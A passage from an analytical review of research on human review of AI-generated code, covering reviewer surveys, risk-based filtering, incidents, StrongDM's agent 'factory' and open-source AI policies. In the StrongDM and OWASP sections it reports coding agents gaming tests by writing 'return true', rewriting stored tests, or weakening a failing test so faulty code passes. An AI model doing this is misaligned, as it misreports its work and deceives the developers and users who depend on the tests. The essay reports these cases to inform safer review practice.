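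Adams and colleagues also say that safety did not suffer when Meta let the safest 50 percent of changes pass the risk check, up from the safest 25 percent. But they give only one set of safety figures for the whole period, so readers can't compare the rates before and after the increase.

A company could settle the matter by also sending a random half of the changes that such a system accepts to a human reviewer, but it would need a great many changes. Suppose engineers later reverse one accepted change in 200, and human review would halve this rate. With 2,000 changes in each group, the company would expect 10 reversals without human review and 5 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 160,000 in each group, it would expect 800 and 400. RADAR has already accepted more than 330,000 changes, so Meta is one of the few companies that could run this experiment.

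Little evidence links the review of agents' pull requests in open source to how well the code works later. Duma, Zhong, Watanabe, Peralta and their colleagues all followed changes only until they were merged, so they can't say whether the changes that people discussed at length worked better afterwards than those that nobody mentioned. The closest evidence comes from the firms Chen and Stratton studied, where the number of bug reports did not change. If developers there submitted about a third more changes without causing more bug reports, then each change caused fewer on average. Reviewers may have caught the extra faults, but many of the additional changes may have been trivial, or the bugs may not have surfaced yet.

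### Whether anyone understood the change

If the colleague who reviewed the library's first pull request had only asked the author to replace the number 3 with a named constant, the author would have made the change, the colleague would have approved it, and the library would have started charging the wrong fees. The log would contain a human reviewer, a comment, a related code change and an approval, so nearly every study described here would have counted the pull request as a success.

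Some review comments could only have come from someone who knew the project. In one case, an agent changed the documentation for a function, and a reviewer pointed out that a different function, in a file the agent had not touched, was the more common choice. Farrag searched 92,042 human comments on agent pull requests for such references to other parts of the code and found them in 6.5 percent. Comments on human pull requests showed a similar pattern. The method misses many references, and even a reviewer who knows the code perfectly may have no reason to mention another part of it. The figure therefore suggests that some reviewers look beyond the altered lines, but it cannot be used to estimate how many do.

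Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's data, people who already knew the code did 82.8 percent of the reviews. This is reassuring, but someone who knows the existing code may still not understand a new change, and that familiarity may fade as agents rewrite more of the program. To find out whether reviewers understood what they approved, a company would have to ask them to explain it and compare their answers with the code.

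## What reviewers say about their own checking

GitHub logs record what reviewers wrote, but researchers have to ask reviewers how well they thought they understood a change and what convinced them to approve it. The answers call for some caution, since developers in METR's study believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

### Review at one large company

Newman and colleagues studied developers at a large software company, presumably Microsoft, where three of the four researchers work. They interviewed 24 developers, including 17 chosen from the busiest reviewers in two large repositories. In July and August 2026 they surveyed another 2,590. They asked different people different questions, so only about 240 to 320 answered each question about how review had changed since AI began writing code.

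Of these, 71 percent agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14 percent disagreed. This shift could be good or bad. Some interviewees said AI tools now clear up small mistakes, which leaves people free to think about the design. Others said there was too much code to read closely, so they had to choose what to look at. The 71 percent presumably includes both groups.

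Fifty-six percent of respondents said they now spend more effort checking that a change solves the right problem, while 15 percent disagreed. The library's reviewer did this by asking what the lending desk had meant. But 44 percent said authors now discuss designs with them less before writing code, while 20 percent disagreed, so some of this effort may replace those earlier discussions.

The table shows how often reviewers said they had certain experiences. The first two columns compare the present with the time before AI-assisted coding and leave out people who saw no change.

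| Experience while reviewing | More often now | Less often now | At least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% | 47% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% | 24% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% | 35% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% | 41% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% | 27% |
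| There was too little evidence of testing | 34% | 34% | 40% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% | 33% |

Reviewers now more often encounter authors who can't explain their code, but only a quarter encounter them at least half the time. One interviewee described asking authors why they had done something and hearing "AI just did this and I left it like that". Descriptions of code changes have improved, which is consistent with the long ones that Claude Code writes. However, some interviewees complained that these often leave out the reason for a change.

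The answers about thoroughness compare the review people did with the review they wanted to do. That gap can grow because people want to check more, so it doesn't prove that reviews have become shallower. One interviewee used to read reliable colleagues' code less rigorously, but now thinks every pull request needs the scrutiny an intern's would get. This reviewer could be checking as closely as ever and still fall short of that standard. Other answers do suggest a real decline. In the survey, 53 percent of respondents said they had less patience and focus for review than before, and 19 percent disagreed.

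One interviewee described an AI-written fix to a mail program that solved the reported problem but would also have caused a fault in how people view their mail "like 99% of the time". The team noticed this only after merging the change. Newman and colleagues don't say whether any users saw the fault, what the tests covered or how carefully anyone had read the code. The change did what the request asked but was wrong for the product, and a reviewer can't discover that kind of error by comparing the altered lines with the description.

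Interviewees complained that code authors ignored comments, repeated mistakes and showed little respect for reviewers' time, but survey respondents said, on balance, that all three happened less often than before. The interviewees were mostly unusually busy reviewers, and many came from a repository with a lot of old code, which AI reportedly handles badly. The survey better represents the typical developer at this company, but the busiest reviewers make a large share of the decisions, so their complaints matter out of proportion to their number.

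### Satisfaction with AI reviewers

Eighty-two percent of respondents had used AI to help them review. Asked about its effects, 78 percent said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4 percent said it had made them worse. Sixty-eight percent said it had made reviewing faster, and 11 percent said it had made it slower.

People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes than people who didn't. This is probably because people with too much to review are more likely to turn to AI for help. If so, AI could be helping them even though they still have more difficulty than others. The correlation rules out only the idea that a team can expect its backlog to disappear once it adopts AI reviewers.

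The 78 percent is good evidence that developers like these tools, but weak evidence that they miss fewer faults. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from an AI review found no more of the planted issues and saved no time, though that experiment used a much older model. Among the survey's respondents, 54 percent said the AI's comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46 percent worried just as often that relying on AI had made their own review insufficient. Newman and colleagues collected strategies for several problems with AI reviewers, such as noisy or overlong comments, but found none for over-reliance.

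### Matched questions about human and AI pull requests

Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions twice, once about pull requests written by people and once about pull requests written mainly by AI. About half of the practitioners had reviewed more than 40 of the latter.

| Answer | Human pull request | AI pull request |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
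| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Blocks the change if a doubt remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves the change and records the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Stops reviewing if nobody clearly owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Of the respondents, 64.9 percent started out trusting AI pull requests less than human-written ones, 24.3 percent trusted both equally and 10.9 percent trusted AI pull requests more. Trust in AI pull requests was typically one step lower on a five-point scale, and the gap was about the same for beginners and veterans.

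The rows about doubt describe a situation where part of the change is probably fine, but the reviewer can't verify it in the time available. The most common response to a human author was to ask for specific evidence, whereas with AI it was to block the change until somebody had resolved the doubt.

Respondents also said they run or inspect tests more often for AI code (65 percent) than for human code (52 percent), even though fewer of them accept tests as sufficient for approval. This combination is sensible because a reviewer who had examined the expected answers in the library's first tests might have noticed the misunderstanding.

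Respondents were far more likely to say that their own reasoning finally convinces them about AI code than about human code, but less likely to say they work through its logic in their heads (46 percent, compared with 56 percent for human code). These two answers are hard to reconcile. Respondents may now reason about AI code by running it. Or they may choose "my own reasoning" because they trust neither the author nor the tests, even if they do little reasoning.

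Respondents described a higher standard of proof for AI code and a different choice of checks, but not more kinds of checks. They selected an average of 2.9 ways of verifying difficult logic in AI code and 3.0 in human code. Half of them also named the same main reason for approving AI code as for approving human code.

The layout of the questionnaire probably enlarged the differences. Rahman and colleagues always put the question about human pull requests first, with the AI version on the same page. Someone who has just rated human code and then sees an almost identical question about AI can easily infer that the researchers expect a different answer. Some of the wording also differed. Respondents could say that they trusted a human author's reasoning, but the corresponding option for AI was to trust the output if the tests passed. The shifts in the table on tests, reasoning and blocking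 are more reliable because they come from options with identical wording. Researchers could remove the effect of order by asking half the participants only about human pull requests and the other half only about AI ones.

The two surveys also seem to disagree about design. Newman's respondents said their attention had moved towards design and intent. Rahman's respondents ranked eight review activities by the time they take. They ranked weighing up the design and learning the intent from the description lower for AI pull requests, and running the code higher. Newman's question compared the present with the past, while Rahman's compared two kinds of author. A reviewer who distrusts an AI's description may also look for the intent elsewhere. Still, the 71 percent isn't enough to conclude that reviewers everywhere now spend their time on design.

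### Who bears the cost

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports further answers, evidently from the same 239 people, so it adds detail to the first survey but isn't independent confirmation of it.

Respondents rated how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automated checks. For minor cleanup, 86 percent were willing when a person had written the change and 74 percent when AI had. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 52 percent were willing when a person had written it and 20 percent when AI had. For security-sensitive code, the figures were 8 percent and 5 percent respectively.

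This pattern suggests that AI authorship matters most where reviewers used to take the author's word. Reviewers don't accept changes to security code on trust, so learning that an AI wrote them should make little difference. With a refactoring, the author claims that the code's behavior hasn't changed, and tests can check this only for the cases they cover, so reviewers had to trust the author about the rest. The researchers treat the differences as upper limits, because the question about AI code again came second and its wording put more emphasis on explanation by a human.

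When the author can't vouch for a claim about the code, the reviewer has to check it, and some respondents resented this. One described changes that save the author ten minutes but add an hour of work for the reviewer. If that is typical, the team loses 50 minutes on each change, although a count of merged pull requests would show only a gain.

Many reviewers respond by requiring the submitter to do more before review starts. Two thirds wanted tests to pass before they would begin reviewing an AI pull request, and 57 percent wanted a clear description. About two thirds said they would postpone or skip a pull request with a vague, generic AI-written description. Only 19 percent applied the same conditions to everyone.

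Some of the harm falls on newcomers. Reviewers often explain their comments at length because they hope the author will learn, but several respondents said they no longer do this for code that looks like unedited AI output. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 62 percent agreed that review felt less like an opportunity for mentoring, and 19 percent disagreed. A newcomer who used AI but worked hard to understand the result may get a short reply meant for someone who didn't. More than half of Rahman's respondents said they would ask a newcomer suspected of submitting careless AI code to show that they understood it, while 13 percent said they would close pull requests that looked like unmodified AI output.

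Reviewers may be harsher in practice than those answers suggest. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 281 project policies in which the most common countermeasure was to close such pull requests aggressively. Maintainers who write policies may face more of these submissions than the average respondent does, which could explain the difference, but people also like to describe themselves as fair.

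### Knowing where to look

Another survey suggests that people can review a change without feeling they fully understand it. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Kerner (2026) reports in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...* that 82 percent of respondents said people still check most or all AI-generated code by hand before merging. But only 26 percent were very confident that they understood it as thoroughly as code written by people. Another 58 percent said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11 percent said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests.

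CodeRabbit benefits if companies conclude that people can't keep up, and some of the respondents were managers describing other people's work. The low confidence is still plausible, since it agrees with what Newman's developers said, and it may even be well calibrated. A reviewer who understands the intent and admits to missing some details is better off than one who wrongly believes they understood everything, as many participants did in the experiments with planted faults. Few organisations could tell which kind of reviewer they have, because only 22 percent of respondents said theirs tracked the defects that reach production.

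In the same survey, 68 percent said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, tried to design a tool for this problem. They worked with JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, and used participatory design, in which future users help design the product. In the first workshop, 17 practitioners wrote down 64 difficulties in reviewing AI changes that cover several files, sorted them into groups, and voted on how serious each group was. Worries about trust received 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous".

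The researchers argue that an agent presents all its code with equal confidence, so reviewers can't tell where it was guessing. They then have to read everything with the same care, which takes too long, or choose where to look without much to go on. Seven of the practitioners returned to sketch a solution, which has three levels:

1. At the overview level, the reviewer sees diagrams of the affected parts of the program and an explanation by the model of what it did and why.
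2. At the file level, the tool marks risky files and lines. It treats code that people have seldom changed as riskier. A second model, called the Judge, marks possible problems with red, yellow and green lights.
3. At the snippet level, the tool divides the change into the smallest sets of edits that can go in together without breaking the program or its tests. Each set appears next to the part of the request that led to it.

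For the library, the overview would show that the change affects billing. The file level would flag the fee calculation if nobody had touched it for years. The snippet level would put the new lines next to the words "three-day grace period", so a reviewer might ask what the phrase meant.

The risk marks would help less with new files, which have no history. The explanation and the Judge's lights also come from language models, so reviewers could over-rely on a green light, just as they do when an AI reviewer flags nothing. The researchers recognise this and want the tool to present the Judge's verdicts as uncertain.

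The researchers showed an animated demonstration of the tool to 43 practitioners, but nobody has yet reviewed real code with it. About a third of the practitioners (35 percent) had attended one of the earlier workshops and so were partly rating their own ideas. Most of the 43 (63 percent) expected the tool to reduce the effort of review, and 52 percent expected it to reduce the effort of judging whether code is trustworthy. They rated the snippet level highest. These opinions are based on a video, and a tool that makes review easier does not necessarily help people find more faults.

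### Stated and observed scrutiny

Sixty-one percent of Rahman's respondents said they require more evidence before approving AI code. In experiments, however, practitioners looked longer at code with an AI label, but it was not clear that they scanned it more closely. The label had no detectable effect on how many wrong revisions people accepted.

The experimental and survey results could both be right. In an experiment, researchers change only the label, while survey respondents probably imagine everything that tends to come with an AI pull request, such as a large change from a stranger who can't answer questions. Rahman and colleagues offer a similar explanation. If this is correct, reviewers are reacting to missing explanations and unknown authors, and a label on otherwise identical code would not make them stricter.

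People may also be describing a standard that they don't have time to meet. They can sincerely believe that AI code needs more evidence and still approve a change without asking for any. Newman's respondents often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, which gives this explanation some support.

Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, reported in 2026 that 96 percent of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48 percent always verified it before committing it (saving it to the project's history). This gap is less striking than it looks, because hardly anyone should fully trust any author's code, and a developer who skips even one check, such as on a corrected spelling mistake, doesn't "always" verify. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027*, 76 percent said they couldn't verify AI code fast enough, which suggests that many skip checks because they lack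 time.

Records of real projects suggest that reviewers are only modestly stricter with AI-written code. In the matched pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues studied, maintainers merged somewhat fewer of those made with Claude Code. The share of Rahman's respondents who said they would block a doubtful change more than doubled when AI had written it, but that answer applies only to changes that reviewers still doubt, and nobody knows how common those are.

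Reviewers have reason to say they are careful. The 11 percent in LeadDev's survey who admit they mostly check that the code runs are therefore probably telling the truth, and the real share may well be higher. Newman's respondents had less reason to hide shallow reviews. Their company was encouraging them to use AI, several interviewees felt under pressure to produce more, and the survey gave them a chance to say that quality was suffering.

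Recruitment probably made the samples look more conscientious than reviewers in general. Newman and colleagues invited only people who had posted a comment on a repository in the previous six weeks, which excluded anyone who had approved every change without commenting. About 9 percent of those invited gave usable answers, and people with strong feelings about review may have been more likely to reply. Rahman and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn and public email addresses from well-known open-source projects, which left out many programmers who work only on private code.

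Language models may also now write some of the responses to online surveys. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues discarded 54 of the 97 responses to their questionnaire because language models appeared to have written them. Rahman and colleagues had no specific test for such responses, but they paid nobody to take part, which left less incentive to cheat, and they read all the written answers, which gave them some chance of noticing it.

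Newman's results also come from a single company with unusually wide access to AI, where 93 percent of respondents had seen an automatic AI reviewer comment on changes they were reviewing. Reviewers without a tool to catch small mistakes may not have been able to shift their attention from details to design. The questions about change also relied on respondents' memories of how they reviewed before AI began writing code, and they may have come to remember that time more favorably as their workload grew.

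The company has logs that could show whether the people who reported less thorough reviews also wrote fewer comments or approved changes faster. But the survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't compare anyone's answers with their reviews. The anonymity probably also made people more honest.

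## Incidents, and organisations that require or drop human review

An incident report can trace a single faulty change from its author to the people it harmed, which logs and surveys seldom do. It is evidence about review only if it establishes who wrote the change, whether a person read it before the merge, and what that person could have noticed. Amazon's outages in March 2026, which the press linked to AI, show that even who wrote a change can be hard to establish.

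### The Amazon outages

Amazon's shopping site failed several times in one week. In the worst outage, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. Amazon blamed "a software code deployment", according to Fortune (2026). In an internal briefing note, the company described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes the note, citing the *Financial Times*.

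Amazon's public account was different. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, the company said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that the root cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not faulty AI-generated code.

The note and the denial could both be accurate, although Amazon sells AI coding tools and so has a reason to play down their role. An "AI-assisted" change might mean that an engineer asked a model how a system works and then wrote the code by hand. The changed lines could look sensible, and a reviewer would have to know that the engineer's information was wrong to catch the mistake. Neither statement shows that a person approved a faulty change written by a model, so the outages are a poor example of failed review of AI code.

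Amazon still responded with a rule that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. That is reasonable if the trouble comes from people who can't judge a model's answers, but it could also take a lot of senior engineers' time. Suppose two senior engineers approve the work of eight junior ones, each of whom submits five AI-assisted changes of 200 lines a week. Each senior engineer would have to read 4,000 lines a week, which takes ten hours at 400 lines an hour. The rule also depends on people admitting that they used AI.

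The faulty mail fix that one of Newman's interviewees described is a better example, though much less dramatic, because AI wrote the change and the team merged it. Developers told Newman and colleagues that such changes can pass their tests, so it takes someone who knows the rest of the product to see the damage. But the account of the mail fix is one person's recollection, and it doesn't establish whether anyone had read the change closely.

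### From one incident to a rate

Even a thorough investigation of one incident would prove only that such a failure can happen. To say how often it happens, a company would also have to count the changes that caused no trouble.

Suppose AI assists with 80 percent of a company's code changes and has no effect on their risk. About eight in ten incidents will then follow AI-assisted changes. A manager could truthfully call this a trend, especially if AI had assisted with only 20 percent of changes a year earlier, but the code would be no worse than before.

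Publicity further biases the record of incidents. A six-hour outage at a huge shop is more likely to make the news than a library overcharging its borrowers by 60 cents. Companies also decide how much to publish about their own mistakes. Anyone looking back at a fault already knows where it was, so it seems easier to spot than it was at the time.

Cases still help show how review fails. A team that hears about the mail fix can ask who on its own staff would have noticed such a fault. It can't use the story to decide whether human review is worth the effort, and organisations have reached opposite conclusions about that.

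### StrongDM's rule against human review

StrongDM makes software that controls who can use a company's computer systems. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, StrongDM co-founder Justin McCarthy (2026) writes that people on the company's AI team must not write code, and that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". He justifies these rules by arguing that agents have improved at working on a program for a long time. They used to accumulate errors until the program collapsed, but from October 2024, with a new version of Claude, they began to make programs more correct as they went. People on the team still specify what they want and correct the system as a whole.

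The team soon found that ordinary tests were not enough. Agents passed narrow tests by writing `return true`, which gives the expected answer without computing it. An agent can also rewrite a test that is stored with the code. The team therefore wrote "scenarios", descriptions of someone using the software from start to finish, and often kept them where the coding agents couldn't see them.

For the library, a scenario might have a borrower return a book ten days late, ask what they owe, and pay. A simulated user follows these steps, and a language model judges whether the result would satisfy a real user. StrongDM defines "satisfaction" as the share of all such runs that would probably satisfy a real user.

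StrongDM's software works with other companies' services, such as Slack and Okta, which manages employees' logins. Those companies limit how often a customer can call their services, so the team had agents build working imitations. Willison (2026), who visited the team, describes the process in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*. An agent received a service's public documentation and wrote a program that behaved the same way. Jay Taylor, who created the imitations, aimed to make them fully compatible with the popular libraries programmers use to connect to the real services. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the imitations.

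This is much stronger evidence than an agent's claim that its own tests pass. If 3,000 runs in a row succeed, the rule of thumb for random testing puts the failure rate below 0.1 percent, provided that the scenarios resemble real use, the imitations are accurate and the judging model's verdicts are correct.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the same kind of technology writes the code and judges it, so both may miss the same faults. The objection is partly right, but people curate the scenarios and other programmers wrote the libraries that Taylor used, so the checks don't all come from one source. A greater weakness is that the test is user satisfaction, and some faults suit the user. A borrower who owes $2.00 and pays $1.40 will be satisfied, as will a dismissed employee who can still log in. A scenario catches such faults only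 if somebody thought to specify the right fee or to check that the login fails. A satisfaction score of 99.9 percent also doesn't show whether the remaining runs contain a small annoyance or a security hole.

Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers to find out whether companies could already run such "lights-off" factories. The best one missed a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. This is only weak evidence against StrongDM's method, because those AI reviewers mostly read code, while StrongDM checks code by running it.

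StrongDM has published some of its work, including a program of about 32,000 lines that stores AI systems' conversation histories. Newman and colleagues mention that people online have criticised the quality of public code from such factories, but these complaints are hard to judge without a count of faults and comparable human-written code. An outsider could count the faults in StrongDM's program by reading it, which would take about 80 hours at 400 lines an hour.

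For another program, StrongDM published only a detailed specification and suggested that readers give it to their own coding agents. Each reader will get a different program, so StrongDM's tests of its own version are little evidence that a reader's version works.

The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team that hasn't spent $1,000 per engineer on model use that day has room for improvement. Willison puts this at about $20,000 a month per engineer and would find the approach far less interesting at that price. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour, $1,000 would pay for ten hours of human review, enough to read 4,000 lines at 400 lines an hour. A factory therefore makes most sense for a company that wants far more code than people could read.

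### Rules that keep a person responsible

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes advice on software security, recommends in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that every AI-generated change have a human owner and that a developer explicitly approve it before the merge. OWASP does not accept an AI reviewer's approval as a substitute. It also recommends recording who approved each change and which tool and model produced it.

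According to OWASP, the most common failure in reviewing agents' work is that people look only for the change they requested and miss edits elsewhere. OWASP gives no figures for this, but its advice to read every altered file, including the tests, is sound, because an agent can get a failing test to pass by weakening it. If the library's test requires a fee of exactly $2.00, the agent might change it to require only that there is a fee, and then the version that charges $1.40 would pass.

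Developers of Debian, a widely used operating system produced by volunteers, voted on eight proposals for an AI policy in August 2026. The strictest, a ban on AI-assisted contributions, needed a three-to-one majority over "none of the above", but 257 voters ranked it below that option and 144 ranked it above. According to Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), the winning proposal neither endorses nor prohibits AI. Contributors must meet the usual standards and are expected to "understand, review, test" a model's output. The project encourages them to disclose their use of AI but doesn't require it. The runner-up, which asked for disclosure of substantial AI help, lost to the winning proposal by 203 votes to 148.

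Debian's resolution asks the person who submits work to review it, but it doesn't ask for a second reader. Newman and colleagues overstate this position when they cite Debian, along with OWASP, as requiring human review of every pull request. The person who wrote the library's first fee program understood the code and tested it, so they could have complied in full, but they were still wrong about the lending desk.

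Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* criticises Debian for adding no new check and relying on careful reading, which is one of the first things people drop when there is too much code. The article cites the security company OX Security, which examined more than 300 repositories and found that AI-written code was no worse line for line than human code, and that the problem was its volume.

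Like Debian, other organisations apply the same standard whatever tool is used. Defra, the British environment department, for example, requires AI-written code to pass the same security checks as hand-written code.

Two studies show how common such rules are in open source. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found 118 AI policies among 1,000 popular GitHub repositories. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 policies by hand after searching 2,000 repositories and adding 36 well-known projects and organisations.

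| Rule on contributions | 118 policies | 281 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Allows AI | 78% | 83.3% |
| Discourages AI (first study) or forbids it (second) | 22% | 14.9% |
| Requires disclosure | 51% | 48.8% |
| Requires a person to check or understand the work | 74% | 67.3% |
| Makes the human contributor accountable | not counted | 43.4% |

These percentages are shares of policies, and most projects don't seem to have one. The larger study found policies in 245 of the 2,000 repositories, or about one in eight. The true share is probably somewhat higher because the study searched only certain files for certain words, but a contributor to a popular project will still usually find no written rule about AI. That may change soon, since 84 of the 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy were created in 2026, and projects have already revised about half of all 92.

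The rise from 78 to 83.3 percent is weak evidence that projects are not becoming more restrictive, because the larger study also covered less popular repositories and defined its categories differently. Hora and colleagues do take the rise as a sign of this.

Disclosure rules are hard to enforce because nothing in the changed code shows who wrote it. The maintainers of Deno, a tool for running JavaScript, promise not to penalise AI use but reject pull requests if they suspect someone has hidden it. The maintainers of Requests, a Python library, want contributors to remove any tag naming a model as co-author and take full ownership of every line. Disclosure may help maintainers decide what to read first, but it probably does less to help them find faults, since the label made no detectable difference to how many wrong revisions people accepted in the experiment by Singh and colleagues.

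A rule that contributors must understand their work is easier to test. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, tell people not to contribute if they can't explain their changes without AI. A maintainer who doubts that someone understands a change can ask about it, though a model may write the answers too. Perhaps for this reason, projects restrict AI more in communication than in code. Of the 281 policies, 27.8 percent forbid AI in communication, and half as many permit it.

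### Reading only the risky changes

A policy between StrongDM's and OWASP's is to have people read only the changes that could do serious harm, which requires someone to decide which changes those are.

Amazon reportedly selects changes for human review based on the author's seniority. OWASP wants a person to approve every change, with extra scrutiny for certain files, mainly scripts and settings that run automatically when a team builds or releases its software. Yang and colleagues recommend matching both human and automated review effort to a change's complexity, because AI reviewers do worse on large and mixed changes. Meta uses a statistical model to estimate each change's risk and sets the level of risk above which a person must read the change.

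Choosing the right changes to review can make up for much of the time reviewers lack. In the example from Adams and colleagues, a risk model flags 10 percent of changes, which include 60 percent of those that would cause incidents. A reviewer who reads only the flagged changes and catches 60 percent of the faulty ones stops 36 percent of all incidents. The overloaded reviewer, who read a random third of the code with the same skill, caught 19 percent of the faults. The advantage would be smaller if the flagged changes were longer or harder to understand, as they probably are.

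Each way of choosing has gaps. A list of sensitive files is easy to understand and argue about, but few people would put the library's late fees on it. A model trained on past incidents can detect risks nobody thought to list, but it can't learn from faults nobody noticed, and borrowers may not notice a wrong fee for years. If authors rate their own changes, those who misunderstood the request will rate their changes as safe.

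A team can check its filter by having someone read a random sample of the changes it let through. If a careful reader finds no serious fault in 300 of them, probably fewer than 1 percent of the changes let through have one, assuming the reader would have noticed it. Newman and colleagues also warn that a tool that directs reviewers to particular places may make them worse at finding faults elsewhere, as the experiment with GPT-4's reviews suggested.

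*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate version, in which AI prepares the pull request, chooses reviewers and comments on the code, while people still make the key decisions. Reviewers would become "supervisory operators of agents", which is very close to the job Bainbridge thought almost impossible in chemical plants. The researchers list automation bias among the unsolved problems, and they haven't yet tested the proposal on working teams.

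### What a signature secures

OWASP intends an approval to mean that a developer "has reviewed and understood the change", but the system records only that someone with permission clicked a button. If the change later breaks something, the record shows that person as the approver.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to a failure in an automated system can take the blame for it, despite having had little power to prevent it, and that this protects the technology and its designers. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

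If a manager expects a reviewer to approve 40 changes a day and one of them breaks the billing system, the log will show who approved the change but not who set the target. Senior engineers at Amazon could end up in the reviewer's position if the company requires their approval without giving them the ten hours a week.

Defenders of named owners can reply that people behave differently when they know they will have to answer for a decision. A 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gives this some support. People in it made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability can therefore help when reviewers could find a fault but might not bother to look. It can't give them knowledge or time they don't have, and it does little for people who are wrong without knowing it, such as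 the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* who missed a defect and were still confident in the code.

A signature has some use even when the signer understood little of the code, because the engineer on call knows whom to ask. If the record also includes which model wrote the code, as OWASP recommends, a team that finds one fault can look for similar ones in that model's other changes. But neither use verifies the code, and signatures don't prove that people understood it.

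The maintainers of uv, a tool for managing Python projects, say that contributors are responsible for the code they publish and maintainers for the code they merge and release. This seems fairer than making the contributor solely responsible, as some projects do, because an outside contributor can't know everything about the program and the maintainers could have refused the change.

Nobody at StrongDM reviews the code, so no reviewer can be blamed for a fault. Stanford Law School asks who would be liable if a fault that no human had seen let the wrong person into a customer's systems: the three engineers, the company that made the model, or StrongDM. It adds that vendors still disclaim liability in much the same words as when people wrote and reviewed every line. This gap in liability is serious, but a hurried approval wouldn't close it, since a customer gains little from the name of someone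 who didn't understand the change. A vendor could instead offer a warranty based on how thoroughly it had tested the software, though according to Stanford nobody had offered one by February 2026. Under such a warranty, the company that chose to skip human review would pay for a missed fault.
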